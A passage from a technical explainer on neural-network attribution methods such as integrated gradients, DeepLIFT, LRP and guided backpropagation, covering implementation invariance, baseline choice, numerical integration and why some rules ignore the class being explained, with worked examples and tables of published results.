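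By the chain rule, the bracket is dh/dα, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes. What remains is

Cond(h) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

which is path integrated gradients with the hidden layer treated as the input. The path is the one the layer's activations take while the input moves in a straight line, and it is usually bent. The sum over input features has disappeared, so ordinary software can compute the result: at each step, multiply the gradient at the neuron by the change in its activation since the last step, and add up the products.

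They then compared the method with DeepLIFT on a network for handwritten digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons furthest above their reference activation, reset them to that reference, and compared the resulting change in the output with the change the scores predicted.

| Method | Mean error, layer 1 | Mean error, layer 2 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
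| Total conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |
| Gradient × difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |

DeepLIFT's clear advantage in the second layer comes entirely from its default rules' use of RevealCancel in the fully connected layers. Rescale, conductance and the plain gradient perform almost equally well. This fits the earlier evidence that saturation is uncommon in digit networks, so the test provides little evidence about networks where integration should help. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against relying on the plain gradient elsewhere, and note that better batching would make conductance run faster. Two of the three researchers had invented DeepLIFT.

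Attributing an output in two stages, first to a hidden layer and then to the inputs, takes more computation if each stage uses integrated gradients. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that this produces a double integral. It avoids the inner integral by treating the hidden layer's relevance as a linear function of its activations near the current input.

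### Two networks that compute the same function

Although DeepLIFT is fast, the 2018 paper does not recommend it in every case, because it lacks implementation invariance. This axiom requires that two networks receive the same scores if they give the same output for every input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that scores should not depend on where training started. A network often has more parameters than its function needs, so different starting points can lead to different parameters for the same function. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) adds that scores without this property may encode unimportant details of the model's structure.

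The example in the 2017 paper uses these two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

The terms ReLU(x_1) − 1 and ReLU(x_1 − 1) differ only when x_1 is below 1, where both networks output zero, so f and g are the same function. The table shows the calculation of the Rescale scores at (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0).

| Quantity | In f | In g |
|---|---|---|
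| First hidden neuron | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Its multiplier | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Total inside the output neuron | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Output | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Output neuron's multiplier | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score of x_1 | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Score of x_2 | −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 × 1 = −1 |

Integrated gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Along the path the inputs are 3α and α, and both networks output zero until α = 0.5. After that the derivatives are 1 and −1, so their averages over the whole path are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying these by the input values, 3 and 1, gives the attributions.

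Rescale differs from this in g because it uses only the two ends of the path. The total inside the output neuron starts at 0, falls to −1/3 and then rises to 1, so the neuron is off for half of the path. The endpoints alone make it appear to be on throughout. Rescale multiplies one neuron's average slope by another's, which does not give the average of the product of their slopes.

The 2017 paper expresses this as an inequality between ratios, but for a single chain of neurons the two sides are equal because the middle difference cancels. The failure occurs only when a neuron has several inputs, as the output neuron does here.

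The paper makes the same criticism of LRP, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats it, but the criticism is too broad. When the denominator includes the bias, LRP's basic rule equals gradient×input in any ReLU network, and it is invariant because the gradient depends only on the function. It gives 3 and −1 for both f and g, although these scores do not add up to the output of 1. Leaving the bias out gives the earlier scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for f and 2 and −1 for g. RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both, but only because this example has one positive and one negative input, which makes its scores equal the inputs' Shapley values.

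### Should the scores depend on the structure?

One reply is that the axiom assumes the point in dispute. Someone who asks how a network reaches its output, and not only which function it computes, should expect an answer that depends on the network's structure. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) describes rule-based methods as message passing, which the structure affects by design. Even *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), which builds invariance into its definitions, allows that one could study methods that depend on the implementation.

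The reply is somewhat persuasive for f and g, because the two sets of scores reflect a real difference in how the networks compute. In g, the threshold of 1 applies only to x_1, so Rescale subtracts it from x_1's score, giving 3 − 1 = 2. In f, the threshold applies to both inputs together, and both scores shrink by half.

For hidden neurons, some dependence on implementation is unavoidable. If we replace a neuron with two copies that each have half its outgoing weight, the function stays the same, but each copy has half the original neuron's conductance. The 2018 paper describes total conductance as implementation invariant, which is correct only if the neurons in question stay the same and only the computation below or above them is rewritten.

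In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) split each layer of the language model BERT into its attention part and its fully connected part. They apply integrated gradients to each part and multiply the results along every route through the layer. They check how closely the product matches integrated gradients applied to the whole layer, because the two may not agree.

But the reply doesn't justify every use of structure-dependent scores. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model relies on postcode is asking about the function, and a score that changes when an engineer rewrites the model's code without changing its outputs is no use for that. A heatmap doesn't show which of its features come from the function and which from the network's structure. Some structural differences also have no computational meaning, as when one network does in two steps of arithmetic what another does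 in one.

### Canonization

Batch normalisation is the most common case of this. During training, such a layer rescales activations using the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. In the finished network those are constants, so for a total z the layer computes

BN(z) = s · (z − μ) + b_BN

where s is the layer's learned weight divided by the standard deviation. If a linear layer z = Σ w_i x_i + b precedes it, the two together are a single linear layer with weights s·w_i and bias s·(b − μ) + b_BN. Canonization replaces the pair with this single layer before computing the scores. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposed it for LRP early on.

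For example, suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a total of 4, and the normalisation layer subtracts 3, which leaves 1. The output has relevance 1, and we use the ε-rule with ε = 1 and the bias in the denominator. In the merged layer, the inputs get 3/2 = 1.5 and 1/2 = 0.5. With separate layers, the normalisation layer first passes back 4/2 = 2, and the linear layer divides this into 3/5 × 2 = 1.2 and 1/5 × 2 = 0.4. The function is the same, but with separate layers the rule absorbs relevance twice. The positive-only rule has a more serious problem when s is negative. Inputs that raise z then lower the normalised value, so applying the rule to the linear layer alone favours the wrong inputs.

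Pahde and colleagues extended the idea to networks such as DenseNet, in which a ReLU separates the normalisation from the next linear layer. They swapped the normalisation and the ReLU, which required shifting the ReLU's threshold, and then merged the normalisation into the linear layer. To measure the benefit, they blurred the highest-scoring regions of photographs step by step and recorded the average drop in the output, with a larger drop indicating better attributions.

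| Network | αβ-rule, original | αβ-rule, merged | ε- and positive-only rules, original | ε- and positive-only rules, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

DenseNet benefited most from the merging, ResNet did not benefit, and one combination for EfficientNet became worse. Pahde and colleagues attribute the EfficientNet result to an unsuitable rule rather than the merging, because the same scores also located the objects poorly. But the merged EfficientNet also did worse than the original at locating objects, so the merging played some part.

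Canonization merges adjacent linear steps, so it removes only the score differences that come from how those steps are split. Neither f nor g has two linear steps in a row, so there is nothing to merge, and Rescale still gives them different scores. Canonization is unnecessary for gradients and integrated gradients because merging leaves the function unchanged.

### The cost of integrating

Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the path, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Too few steps give noticeably inaccurate scores. In the saturating network, for example, using five steps and taking the gradient at the end of each interval gives each input 0.4 instead of 0.5.

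The paper recommends adding up the scores, comparing the sum with f(x) − f(x̄), and using more steps if the two differ. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap equals the numerical error of the path integral summed over all features. But errors in individual scores can cancel out in the sum.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the error from approximating the integral with a sum. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant along the part of the path within each piece. They located every point where the path crosses between pieces and used one gradient per piece to compute the exact integral. On three networks for small photographs, they compared this with the usual sum, using enough steps for the totals to match approximately.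 The individual scores were still off by 24% to 45% on average.

The usual sum took about 137 to 269 steps on average to get consistently within 5%, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at the two ends of each interval, took about 92 to 223. It was less accurate for some images, so the researchers recommend checking any choice against exact values on a test set. The exact method needed 2,583 to 14,065 gradients per image, which limits it to fairly small networks.

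Another option is to space the points unevenly. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound and places the points to minimise it. Each interval adds to the bound in proportion to its squared width and to how fast the gradient is changing there. The derivation assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but in a ReLU network the gradient jumps, so the bound is only a rough guide for those networks. *IDGI* (2023) argues that each step adds noise to the explanation even when the integration is accurate.

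Using more steps doesn't help if the network behaves strangely along the path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* objects to Shapley values partly because they require running the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may look nothing like the training data. The same objection applies to integrated gradients. For most of the photographs in the 2016 study of Inception, nearly all of the change in output that the scores add up to occurred where the images on the path were very dark. In a language model, the points between a zero vector and a word's vector generally don't correspond to any word. DeepLIFT doesn't use intermediate points, but its baseline can be just as unlike the training data.

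## How the choice of baseline changes the scores

Complete scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), so changing the baseline can change both the total and how it is divided. For the saturating network h = ReLU(1 − i_1 − i_2), y = 1 − h at the input (1, 1), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the following scores.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Change in total inside h | Change in h | ReLU's multiplier | Score of i_1 | Score of i_2 | Sum |
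|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, i_2 gets twice the score of i_1 because it has moved twice as far from its baseline value. In the third row, the output had already reached 1 at the baseline, so there is no change to explain. Each set of scores is complete and reasonable for its own comparison. But a reader who saw the third row without its baseline might conclude that the network ignores both inputs. Integrated gradients gives the same scores as Rescale here, so switching between these methods would not prevent this misreading.

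### Features that equal their baseline value

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both multiply a feature's difference from the baseline, x_i − x̄_i, by a measure of how strongly the output responds to the feature. A feature that equals its baseline value therefore scores zero, however much the network relies on it.

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied integrated gradients to Inception V4, an image network, with an all-black baseline. In a picture of a killer whale, the black parts of the animal got almost no credit. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem, since pixels of that colour score zero.

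They also describe a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Suppose a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets a score of zero, although it is the reason for the alarming prediction. That score is correct for this comparison, because the patient and the baseline have the same blood sugar. The mistake was using 0 to represent a missing reading.

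### The hidden zero in gradient×input and LRP

Gradient×input has no baseline setting, but its baseline is effectively zero because it multiplies each derivative by x_i, the feature's difference from zero. What zero means depends on how the data is encoded.

For example, suppose a linear model's output rises by 2 for every degree of temperature, and the temperature is 10°C. If the input is in degrees Celsius, temperature gets a score of 20. If it is in kelvins, the input is 283.15 and the score is 566.3. If it is in degrees above an average of 15°C, the input is −5 and the score is −10. The three models make identical predictions because their biases compensate for the different zero points, but the scores differ in size and even in sign.

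*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses the choice of baseline for a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified three-variable model of convection. In the original coordinates, the system never visits the all-zero state in its usual motion. Standardising the inputs makes zero the average state, which is often a more sensible baseline. But the average of many weather maps may not be a possible weather map either.

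The basic LRP rule has the same implicit zero baseline as gradient×input, since the two are equal in ReLU networks when LRP's denominator includes the bias. Neither method runs the network on that baseline, so both could miss the rise in the saturating network's output.

Other LRP rules compare each neuron's inputs with that neuron's own root point, so there is generally no single baseline input for the whole network. In the test by Higgs and colleagues, the scores from gradient×input correlated at 0.95 with those from the ε- and γ-rules, but at only 0.68 with those from the positive-only rule. The maps they show for the positive-only rule use it in just one layer and the ε-rule in all the others.

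### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built a test around this dependence on encoding in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They trained a network on MNIST digits, with pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons and reached 98.3% accuracy. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black was −1 and white was 0.

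The second network needed no training, because changing each first-layer bias from b to b − Σ w_i m_i exactly cancels a shift of the inputs by m. The activations, output and gradient all stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanation should stay the same too, a requirement they call input invariance.

A single pixel with a weight of 2 shows why gradient×input fails. In the first network, white is 1 and black is 0, so a white pixel scores 2 × 1 = 2 and a black one scores 0. In the second, white is 0 and black is −1, so a white pixel scores 0 and a black one scores 2 × (−1) = −2, which moves the nonzero score from the white digit to the black background.

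| Method | Same heatmap in both networks? |
|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Yes |
| Gradient×input | No |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | No |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Yes |
| LRP, as deep Taylor decomposition with a zero root point | No |
| PatternAttribution | Yes |

Averaging the scores over noisy copies of the input, a technique called SmoothGrad, didn't change whether a method passed. PatternAttribution, which some of the same researchers had developed, passed because it uses the covariance of the data, which doesn't change when a constant is added. The black baseline passed because Kindermans and colleagues defined it as the darkest value in the dataset, which moved from 0 to −1 along with the images.

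The black baseline failed once the shift varied from pixel to pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a pattern of checkered boxes to every image and corrected the biases, the boxes appeared in the heatmaps of every method in the lower part of the table except PatternAttribution. They could also choose the pattern to produce a particular heatmap. Adding m = ŝ/∇f(x) − x to an image x makes gradient×input give the chosen scores ŝ, because the gradient multiplied by x + m is then ŝ. They used this to make a hand-drawn cat appear as the explanation for a digit, limiting the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. They note that anyone would spot the cat, but that similar tampering with an audio or language model could go unnoticed.

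The algebra holds for any network whose first layer has biases, so it matters little that they compared the heatmaps by eye on an easy dataset. It is less clear how much the result counts against integrated gradients. An all-zero baseline is a black image for the first network and a white image for the second, so the two sets of scores measure contributions relative to different images. If the baseline had received the same shift as the data, x − x̄ and the gradients along the path would have been the same in both networks, and so would the scores. This also holds for the checkered boxes and the cat. They did not test DeepLIFT, but its scores would also match with a shifted baseline, since every neuron would have the same difference from reference in both networks.

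The remedy is to define the baseline in terms of the data, for example as "a black image", and to preprocess it in the same way as the input. Gradient×input and LRP don't have this option in their standard form. Normalising the data before computing the scores can cancel a particular shift, but Kindermans and colleagues caution that this doesn't protect against every transformation.

### Four baselines for one temperature map

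The scores can also depend on the baseline for a better reason than the encoding. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a small network on 70 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. Given a map of one year's temperatures from one simulation, the network had to estimate the global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. It therefore had to separate the effect of influences such as greenhouse gases from natural fluctuations such as El Niño. On ten further simulations, its average error was 0.068°C.

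For a map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction with four baselines.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Total to explain | Where the scores were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
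| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The second row shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century, and the fourth shows which made it cooler than the late twenty-first. The Himalayas matter in both comparisons but not in the first row. Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, a method based on DeepLIFT, gave nearly identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest the maps were so similar because the network is small and nearly linear. They warn that when two methods are compared using different baselines, a difference caused by the baselines can be mistaken for a difference between the methods.

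With an all-zero baseline, a region's score is its temperature multiplied by an average derivative, so warm regions score high partly because they are warm. The tropics would score highest even for a network that only averaged the map. Mamalakis and colleagues' interpretation of the first row, that the network had learned about the heat stored in the tropics, is therefore doubtful.

The results are more informative where the scores do not follow the temperature differences. The Arctic and Antarctic had warmed strongly since 1850–1880 but got negligible scores. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable signal. The strong El Niño pattern in the 2025 map also got no notable score, which fits the task of ignoring natural fluctuations.

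They also claim that a single baseline should be enough for classifiers, because the classes already supply the comparison. But the classes only specify which output to explain. In a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 15 years, comparing the patient with the general population gives different scores for the same output than comparing him with people his own age, as an example below shows.

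### Baselines for photographs

The baseline for a classifier's input should be neutral, but it isn't obvious what a neutral photograph looks like. Sturmfels and colleagues considered several alternatives to a single-colour baseline, all of which have drawbacks.

- The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to the permitted value furthest from its actual one. No pixel can then equal its baseline, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the image, rather like a photographic negative.
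- A blurred copy removes detail in a way that people find natural. However, a pixel similar to its neighbours barely changes, so the scores favour edges and fine texture over smooth areas.
- Random noise favours no colour, but some pixels will match the noise by chance and score close to zero.

To compare baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and measured how far the logit fell. Uniform noise and randomly chosen training images, each averaged over many draws, did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring them.

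The last result shows why such a test cannot determine which baseline is best. The test removes a pixel by replacing it with something else, and a baseline is likely to do well when the test replaces pixels in the same way. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline. They also point out that they used 500 samples for every method, although a constant baseline needs fewer than a random one to produce stable scores.

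### Letter frequencies and shuffled DNA

DNA has no equivalent of an image's black background. Networks usually read each position as four numbers, one for each letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. An all-zero baseline therefore represents a position with no letter, which cannot occur.

Suppose a position in a linear model has weights of 2 for A and 0 for C, G and T. With an all-zero baseline, an A scores 2. Adding 5 to all four weights and subtracting 5 from the bias changes no predictions, because every real sequence has exactly one letter at that position, but it raises the A's score to 7.

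The letter-frequency reference in the DeepLIFT paper (0.3 for A and T, 0.2 for C and G) avoids this. The four scores at the position sum to 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.4 with the original weights, and to 7 − (0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 5) = 1.4 with the new ones. This sum measures how much more an A adds to the output than an average letter would. The drawback is that the training inputs never contain such a mixture of letters.

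Shuffled copies of the sequence are made of real letters, but a shuffle may have the same letter as the original at a given position, and the original letter then scores zero. If 30% of the letters are A, this happens to a typical A in about 6 of 20 shuffles. Averaging over many shuffles makes up for this, but each shuffle requires its own backward pass.

The two references also differ in what counts as neutral. Suppose a network counts the letters G and C, and a 200-letter sequence contains 120 of them.

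| Reference | Output at reference | Score of each G or C | Score of each A or T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter frequencies (40% G or C) | 80 | +0.6 | −0.4 | 40 |
| Average over random shuffles | 120 | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

Shuffling keeps the number of each letter the same, so the total is zero even though this network uses only the letter counts. A shuffled baseline is helpful for finding motifs, which depend on letter order, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether a network relies on the overall mix of letters.

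### Averaging over many references

The same averaging works for any kind of data. The user computes the scores against each of many references and takes their mean. The averaged scores add up to f(x) minus the average output on the references.

Expected gradients does this for integrated gradients. In the variant that Sturmfels and colleagues describe, each sample consists of a random training example x̄ and a random point α on the path from it to the input. The score is the mean over k samples:

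(1/k) Σ (x_i − x̄_i) · ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i

The random points cover both the references and the paths, so the method does not need a separate integral for each reference. However, the sum approaches completeness more slowly than with a single baseline. *Local path integration for attribution* (2023) argues that the method often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

DeepSHAP does the same for DeepLIFT. The original version, by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee (2017), ran DeepLIFT once with the average input as the reference. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) argue for averaging the scores rather than the references when the model is nonlinear. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) had already rewritten Shapley-based scores as such an average.

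The difference is easy to see in the saturating network at (1, 1) with the references (0, 0) and (2, 2). The average reference is also (1, 1), so both inputs score zero. Computing the scores separately gives each input 0.5 with the reference (0, 0) and 0 with (2, 2), because the output is 1 at both (1, 1) and (2, 2). Each input's average score is therefore 0.25. The two averages add up to 0.5, the difference between the output of 1 and the average reference output of 0.5.

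Chen and colleagues also extended the method to chains of different models, such as a neural network whose output feeds a set of decision trees. This extension is called G-DeepSHAP in the journal version. Using a network that classified small photographs with 75.56% accuracy, they compared a black baseline with 1,000 random training images. The black baseline gave dark pixels little credit even in images where they were common, while averaging over the training images gave them a large share.

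The black baseline has been described as biased, but averaging scores over several references can change which pixel values score zero instead of removing the problem. If a pixel has a value of 0.5, a weight of 2 and references of 0 and 1, its two scores are +1 and −1, which average to zero. In a linear model, averaging over references gives the same scores as using their mean, so a feature equal to its mean reference value scores zero. In a nonlinear model the average need not be zero, but scores of opposite sign can still cancel. Checking how much a score varies between references would reveal this.

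Averaging also leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) classifies DeepLIFT as a biased estimate of Shapley values for a single baseline, and DeepSHAP as a biased estimate of "marginal" Shapley values, in which absent features take their values from a reference sample regardless of the features that are present. This can create impossible combinations, such as a child's height with an adult's weight.

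The alternative is to fill in absent features with values that are likely given the ones present. Suppose a model outputs x_1 and ignores x_2, but the two are always equal in the data and average 0. When both are 1, knowing either one is enough to expect an output of 1, so this approach gives each a Shapley value of 0.5, even though the model ignores x_2. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to such results. They argue that different versions of Shapley values give such different scores that uniqueness is meaningless as a justification for using them, and they recommend a version with an explicit baseline.

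### Choosing the comparison deliberately

Shrikumar and colleagues advise DeepLIFT users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and to consider several references. In 2017 they left open how to find a good reference from the data.

Chen and colleagues offer one rule for choosing a baseline and demonstrate it on a network that predicts death within 15 years from health survey data. With the general population as the baseline, a 74-year-old man's age and sex got large scores. With other older men as the baseline, his sex no longer mattered and his age mattered less, while his physical activity mattered much more because he was more active than most men his age. The second comparison is closer to what an epidemiologist would want. To find such groups automatically, Chen and colleagues cluster people by meaningful features that cannot be changed, such as age and sex.

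One test of the scores replaced features with the average values for older men. Scores computed with references from the cluster did substantially better than those computed with references from the general population. This confirms that the cluster-based scores fit the narrower question, but it can't show that the narrower question is the better one to ask, because the test's replacement values came from the same group as the cluster references.

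To learn why a network saw one class instead of another, one can also deliberately choose a counterfactual baseline, which is a similar input from the other class. *GANMEX* (2021) uses a generative network to produce such baselines for images, and criticizes the field because baseline selection is "typically treated as an afterthought". This method requires a second network, whose errors can end up in the explanation. For example, if it changes the background along with the object, the background will receive credit.

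### A defect or a question

Kindermans and colleagues treat dependence on the baseline as a threat to reliability, since the scores can change while the model stays the same. Mamalakis and colleagues regard this dependence as unavoidable and useful, because attribution is not well defined without a baseline. Sarpong and Commey take a similar view and list the baseline among five choices that determine what an attribution means.

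The two sides are partly talking about different things. Score changes caused by switching from degrees Celsius to kelvins have no useful meaning, and using an explicit baseline that is converted along with the inputs prevents them. Comparing with 1850 instead of 2100 also changes the scores, but that change is informative. Even a linear model needs such a comparison, so a better attribution method could not remove this dependence.

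Higgs and colleagues offer some evidence that methods with a hidden baseline and methods with an explicit one measure different things. Because the equations of the Lorenz-63 system are known, they could calculate the scores each kind of method should give if the network had learned the system perfectly. Except for the positive-only rule, the sizes of the methods' scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those calculated for the same kind of method, and at 0.19 to 0.33 with those calculated for the other kind. But the methods with a hidden baseline also use the gradient at a single point, while those with an explicit baseline use larger changes, so the baseline may explain only part of the gap.

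A more serious worry is that people can choose a baseline that gives the scores they want. Chen and colleagues consider it an advantage that comparing older men with older men lowers the scores for age and sex, since patients can change neither. In a discrimination audit this would be a disadvantage, because a lender that compared each rejected woman only with other women would always find a score of exactly zero for sex, whatever its model did. The scores would still be complete. An auditor would need to know the reference group, and would do better to specify it before seeing any scores.

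## Rules that lose track of the class being explained

Attribution scores explain one chosen output, usually the logit of one class. The scores for "cat" should differ from the scores for "dog", but under several popular backward rules they hardly do. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) used the positive-only LRP rule to explain the same photograph twice, once for the class "Persian cat" and once for "King Charles spaniel". With both heatmaps scaled to between 0 and 1, the differences between them added up to 0.00037.

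Positive-only LRP discards negative contributions. Guided backpropagation, which has the same problem, discards negative derivatives.

### Guided backpropagation and the image itself

In ordinary backpropagation, a derivative δ passes down through a ReLU if the neuron was on, whatever the sign of δ. Guided backpropagation also requires δ to be positive, and otherwise passes down zero. An older method, DeconvNet, passes δ down if it is positive, whether or not the neuron was on.

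Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, compared the gradient, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet on VGG-16 with a picture of a tabby cat. When they explained a randomly chosen class instead of the top one, the gradient map changed greatly. The maps from the other two methods looked much cleaner but barely changed. They argue that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image.

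For example, suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0), and four filters respond to it, with weights (2, 1), (2, −1), (1, 2) and (1, −2). The filters' output weights are +1, −1, −1 and +1 for class A, and the signs are reversed for class B.

| Method | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |

All four filters have a positive first weight, since the patch (1, 0) would not activate them otherwise. The gradient adds some filters and subtracts others, so what they have in common cancels and the difference between the classes remains. Guided backpropagation only adds filters, so their common part, which is the patch itself, builds up.

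Nie and colleagues prove this for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. As the number of filters grows, guided backpropagation approaches the input image for every class, while the gradient approaches random noise. Small filters make the reconstruction easy. About a thousand filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The result extends to deeper random networks.

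Trained filters are not random, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. They cover fewer directions than random filters, and image patches that activate none of them drop out of the map. This may be why guided backpropagation removes some of the background in a trained network. The map can therefore depend on what the network has learned and still contain almost no information about the chosen class.

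### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues found a different mechanism in positive-only LRP. The rule computes each layer's relevances by multiplying those of the layer above by a matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i in the layer below. No entry is negative, because the rule drops negative contributions, and each column adds up to 1.

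Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

Z = [0.8 0.4; 0.2 0.6]

The semicolon separates the rows. Explaining class 1 starts with the relevances (1, 0), and explaining class 2 starts with (0, 1). (Both outputs are set to 1 here to keep the numbers simple.)

| Layers | Scores for class 1 | Scores for class 2 | Gap in first score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.400, 0.600) | 0.4 |
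| 2 | (0.720, 0.280) | (0.560, 0.440) | 0.16 |
| 4 | (0.675, 0.325) | (0.650, 0.350) | 0.026 |
| 8 | (0.667, 0.333) | (0.666, 0.334) | 0.0007 |

Each layer replaces the two lists with weighted averages of the two columns, and these averages lie closer together than the columns do. In the limit, the columns of the product are proportional to each other, so the product has rank one and turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list. The choice of class then affects only the overall size of the scores, and scaling a heatmap for display removes that difference too.

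Sixt and colleagues prove that this also happens when the matrices differ from layer to layer, provided they approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. A convolutional layer mixes only neighbouring positions, so relevance converges more slowly across the whole image.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so the degree of convergence has to be measured. Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance lists and compared what reached the first layers. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists with the same direction, generally reached at least 0.99 for all the modified rules except DeepLIFT. On a network of only six layers, the similarity for the positive-only rule came within a millionth of 1. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 converged too, although it keeps some negative contributions.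 With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG-16, but its heatmaps were noisy.

They also compared the heatmap for the correct class with one for a random class, using 200 photographs. They measured similarity with SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. The converging rules scored very close to 1, and the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

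Gu, Yang and Tresp had already found nearly identical LRP maps for different classes on three image networks (*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, 2018). They attributed this to the ReLUs and max pooling, which let relevance reach only the active neurons, and those are the same for every class. This restriction isn't enough to explain the result, because gradient×input is also limited to active neurons and its scores still change with the class. Even when relevance reaches the same neurons, the amount and sign each one receives can depend on the class.

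### Why DeepLIFT escaped

DeepLIFT keeps positive and negative contributions apart, but a negative weight turns negative credit in one layer into positive credit in the layer below, and vice versa. The rank-one argument therefore doesn't apply. Sixt and colleagues tested this by changing DeepLIFT so that the two kinds of credit never mixed. Each then formed its own chain of non-negative matrices, and the scores converged as predicted. This test is better evidence for the mechanism than the comparison between methods because it changes only one thing.

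Mixing positive and negative entries can even make explanations diverge. With the matrix [1.5 −0.5; −0.5 1.5], three layers turn the two starting lists into (4.5, −3.5) and (−3.5, 4.5). The classes remain distinct, but the positive and negative scores grow in magnitude and increasingly cancel each other. The basic LRP rule behaves this way too, because it equals gradient×input in ReLU networks.

Guided backpropagation isn't multiplication by a fixed matrix, so the rank-one theorem does not cover it. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer one explanation for both methods in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. Each rule deletes terms that would pull the backward signal away from the neurons' activations, so the signal becomes more like the activations at every layer, and finally like the image. On VGG-16, the maps resembled the input more closely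 as Zheng and colleagues applied the modified rules to more layers.

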